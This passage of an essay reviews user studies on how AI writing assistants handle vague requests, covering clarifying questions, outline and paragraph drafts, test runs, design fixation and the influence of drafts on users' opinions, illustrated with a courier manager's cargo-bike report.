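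Kim and colleagues recruited 75 people online to write a story, a poem or a personal essay with an AI model. Each person used unchanged Qwen, Qwen with the prompt, or DiscoverLLM, and exchanged at least eight messages with it. Of the DiscoverLLM users, 84% rated the interaction at least 7 out of 10, compared with 78% for unchanged Qwen and 72% for Qwen with the prompt. With about 25 people per group, the gap between 84% and 78% is one or two people. DiscoverLLM's ratings were already higher after three turns, and its users took no longer than the others.

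The comments help explain the ratings. People said unchanged Qwen followed commands but repeated itself. They said Qwen with the prompt offered options that gave them ideas, but "wasted time" before starting. Some felt DiscoverLLM had anticipated what they were thinking, while others found its options "overwhelming" or "a bit standardised". One complained that it had deleted an idea they only wanted adjusted.

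The simulations included CollabLLM, but the study with people did not, and no group used a model designed to list its assumptions. The study therefore can't show whether a draft with stated assumptions works better than clarifying questions. Even DiscoverLLM's gain over unchanged Qwen has several possible causes, since DiscoverLLM offered more options and had also learned from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

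The simulations also leave out preferences that a draft creates. Kim and colleagues assume that the user already leans towards every intent in the tree and never abandons one after discovering it. They acknowledge that people with no direction may form their wishes during the conversation, which would give the assistant more influence over them.

### An outline for scope, a paragraph for tone

Some people respond to an assistant that guesses badly by writing longer instructions. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals experienced with AI to describe a project lasting several months, once for a human colleague and once for an AI, with 20 minutes for each version. The versions for the AI averaged 346 words, and those for the colleague averaged 175. Participants gave the colleague a goal and room to explore, but gave the AI detailed steps, lists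 of sources and rules for checking in. One designer wrote "Never make assumptions" and told the AI to report at least once a day.

But participants also said that people often start without a clear idea of what they want. Someone in that position can write 346 words of instructions and still leave out the most important thing.

Petridis and colleagues propose that assistants produce rough drafts, do small test runs and check in at agreed points, but they haven't built or tested any of this. Their participants wrote instructions that no AI carried out, so the study is evidence of what people expect from AI, not of whether the proposals work.

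The most useful proposal is to match the draft to the uncertainty. For a literature review, the assistant might show a list of themes to check the scope, or one finished paragraph to check depth and tone. An outline of the courier report could look like this:

> 1. Dutch rules for electric bikes
> 2. Five cargo bikes compared
> 3. Cost of buying over five years
> 4. Recommendation

The manager can see that leasing and theft are missing. Like a plan, though, an outline leaves tone and depth open. A finished paragraph gives her a sample of both:

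> Each bike costs €4,000 and saves about €190 a month in fuel and parking, so it pays for itself in 21 months. We recommend ten bikes for the city centre, where our vans lose the most time.

She may realise that her director will want to see repair costs, or that "we recommend" sounds too firm for a first proposal. She can't tell from the paragraph whether the report will cover theft. She can read both samples in about a minute, and the assistant can replace either one in seconds.

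If the assistant writes the paragraph before doing the research, the figures are invented, and the assistant should mark them as placeholders. Otherwise, the manager may still remember "21 months" after the real calculation gives 34.

In a test run, the assistant does a small version of the job from start to finish. It might compare two bikes and find that leasing companies only give prices on request, a problem that neither the outline nor the paragraph would reveal. The assistant could also prepare material for a decision at a check-in. Petridis and colleagues suggest that an assistant unsure whether to include unpublished papers could draft one version of the review with them and one without.

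### Questions that make users think

A user who can't yet answer an assistant's question may find the answer by trying to write it down. Bernadette Tix tested this in 2024 with a document generator that asks three questions and then writes two versions, one based on the request and the answers and one based on the request alone.

*Follow-Up Questions Improve Generative AI Output and User Experience* (Tix, 2024) describes a pilot study that Tix also published with Kim Binsted. Eight people used the generator with GPT-3.5, and their 14 sets of ratings were almost identical for the versions written with and without their answers to follow-up questions. They saw no point in questions about simple facts, such as the name of their organisation, because they could fill those in later, but they valued questions that made them think about their needs in a new way. The versions written without their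 answers sometimes introduced ideas that they liked but hadn't asked for, while the other versions tended to repeat their own words.

Tix then changed the prompts to encourage thought-provoking questions and more original documents. She reports the larger online study in *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (2024). It had 65 participants, who requested 71 documents, including a letter to parents about a robotics club and a divorce letter to a cat. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini Pro wrote both versions of each document. Participants compared the two side by side and could then revise each up to three times.

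| | Version with answers | Version without answers | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred, before revision | 41 | 25 | 5 |
| More useful, before revision | 40 | 22 | 9 |
| Preferred, after revision | 18 | 13 | 5 |
| More useful, after revision | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Tix gives *p* = 0.028 for the first row, apparently from a one-sided test. A two-sided test of the same counts gives about 0.07, so the evidence for a general preference is weaker than the reported value suggests. The result for usefulness is below 0.05 with either test.

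Neither difference was significant after revision, but participants revised documents in only 36 cases, so the test had less power. Among those who preferred one version, the share choosing the one with answers fell only slightly, from 62% to 58%, while for usefulness it fell from 65% to 52%. This suggests that a few corrections can partly replace questions. The comparison also favoured the version with answers, because only its prompt included a request for "creative original insights".

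The survey better supports the idea that questions help people think. In it, 74% of participants agreed that answering had made them consider their request in new ways, and 59% disagreed that it was annoying. For the courier manager, "What would make your director say no?" might be more useful than "Who will read this?"

More recent evidence shows a disadvantage of asking. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people make three everyday decisions each, such as choosing an apartment or arranging for someone to install a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of the three recommendations each person received broke a requirement in the written brief. For example, a recommendation might match a preference for professional installation but miss the one-week deadline.

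People who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied, though their general trust in the assistant was no higher. But they spent less time checking the recommendations and more often accepted them unchanged, including the faulty ones. They were also more likely to miss a mistake in a part of the recommendation that a question had covered.

Some of the difference may be reasonable, because recommendations based on people's answers probably fitted their preferences better and needed fewer changes. But that doesn't justify accepting a recommendation that broke the brief. Such mistakes were hard to notice anyway. In a pilot without this comparison, only six of 21 people identified a broken requirement, and one identified a factual error.

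In the model, a question about leasing could therefore make the manager less likely to notice a wrong budget. Suppose her detection rate for the budget falls from 0.95 to 0.8. The stated budget assumption then takes five minutes on average instead of 2.5, so the two-minute question effectively takes about 4.5 minutes. That is still about half the time it takes to state the leasing assumption in a long report. In a short report, stating it already took slightly less time than asking, and the difference is now larger.

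### When the first draft narrows the choice

Jo and colleagues warned that an early draft can anchor the user. Designers use "fixation" to mean staying so close to an early example that other ideas get little attention. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a team planning cleaner city transport. Someone suggests electric buses, and the team discusses electric vehicles for an hour until an intern who arrived late asks about bicycles.

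In one experiment, 60 people had 20 minutes to sketch as many ideas as possible for a chatbot's avatar. Everyone first saw an example with 14 distinctive features. One group worked without further help, another could search Google Images, and a third could generate pictures with Midjourney. Each sketch's fixation score was the share of the 14 features that it repeated.

The Midjourney group had the highest fixation scores, and its ideas were fewer, less varied and less original than those of the group without help. Having to write prompts may have used up some of the 20 minutes, which could explain the smaller number of ideas but not the copying. Some participants also became fixated on the AI's pictures instead of the original example.

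The courier manager needs one good report rather than many ideas, so fixating on the first draft harms her only if that draft starts from the wrong idea. For example, it might focus on cargo bikes when a small depot in the city centre would solve more of her delivery problem.

AI writing can also shift what people believe. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to favour one side, and it shifted both the opinions in their posts and the views they reported in a survey afterwards.

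*Reactive Writers* (2026) helps explain how this happens. Based on 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions, it reports that writers often started judging the AI's suggestions before they had finished thinking for themselves. The suggestions then gave them directions to develop. The writers didn't notice this influence and felt in full control, because they could always edit the text. So if the manager says "Yes, that's exactly what I wanted", she may not have wanted it before she read the draft.

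The amount of text may matter too. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites earlier research suggesting that paragraph-length suggestions influence opinions more than shorter ones. This is a reason to show the outline before the finished paragraph, at least while the manager is still deciding what to recommend. *Inkspire* (2025) explores a similar idea in design by giving people rougher versions of AI images instead of polished ones.

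### Making drafts differ where it matters

Showing several versions doesn't always prevent fixation. Midjourney returned four images for every prompt, and its users still fixated more than the other groups, probably because images made from the same prompt share the same assumptions. Kim and colleagues also found that the options their models offered often lacked variety. They cite a design study by Dow and colleagues (2010) in which, according to its title, "parallel prototyping" led to better results and more divergence, but that study predates generative AI.

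Two drafts about buying different cargo bikes would leave the courier manager with the same hidden choice. A more useful pair would differ on a decision that affects everything else:

> A. Lease forty bikes now and give up most of the vans.
> B. Rent ten bikes for three months, keep the vans, and decide afterwards.
>
> Both versions assume that bikes are the answer. If late deliveries are the main problem, a depot in the city centre might help more.

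The note below the drafts states an assumption they share, which the manager couldn't discover by comparing them. The assistant could instead write only version B and mention the alternative in a sentence, which would take less time to read. But she may then favour version B simply because she can picture it more clearly.

None of these experiments tested either remedy. A suitable test would give people one draft, one draft with a stated alternative, or two contrasting drafts, and randomly vary which recommendation appears first. If a format reduces the draft's influence, people's final choices should depend less on that order. The test should use real decisions, because someone who doesn't care about the outcome may accept whatever comes first.

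Before it shows the manager anything, the assistant could also ask her, "If you had to decide today, what would you do, and what worries you about it?" Her answer may be as short as "probably lease a few and see, but I'm worried about theft." If the draft then recommends buying forty bikes, she can compare it with what she wrote.
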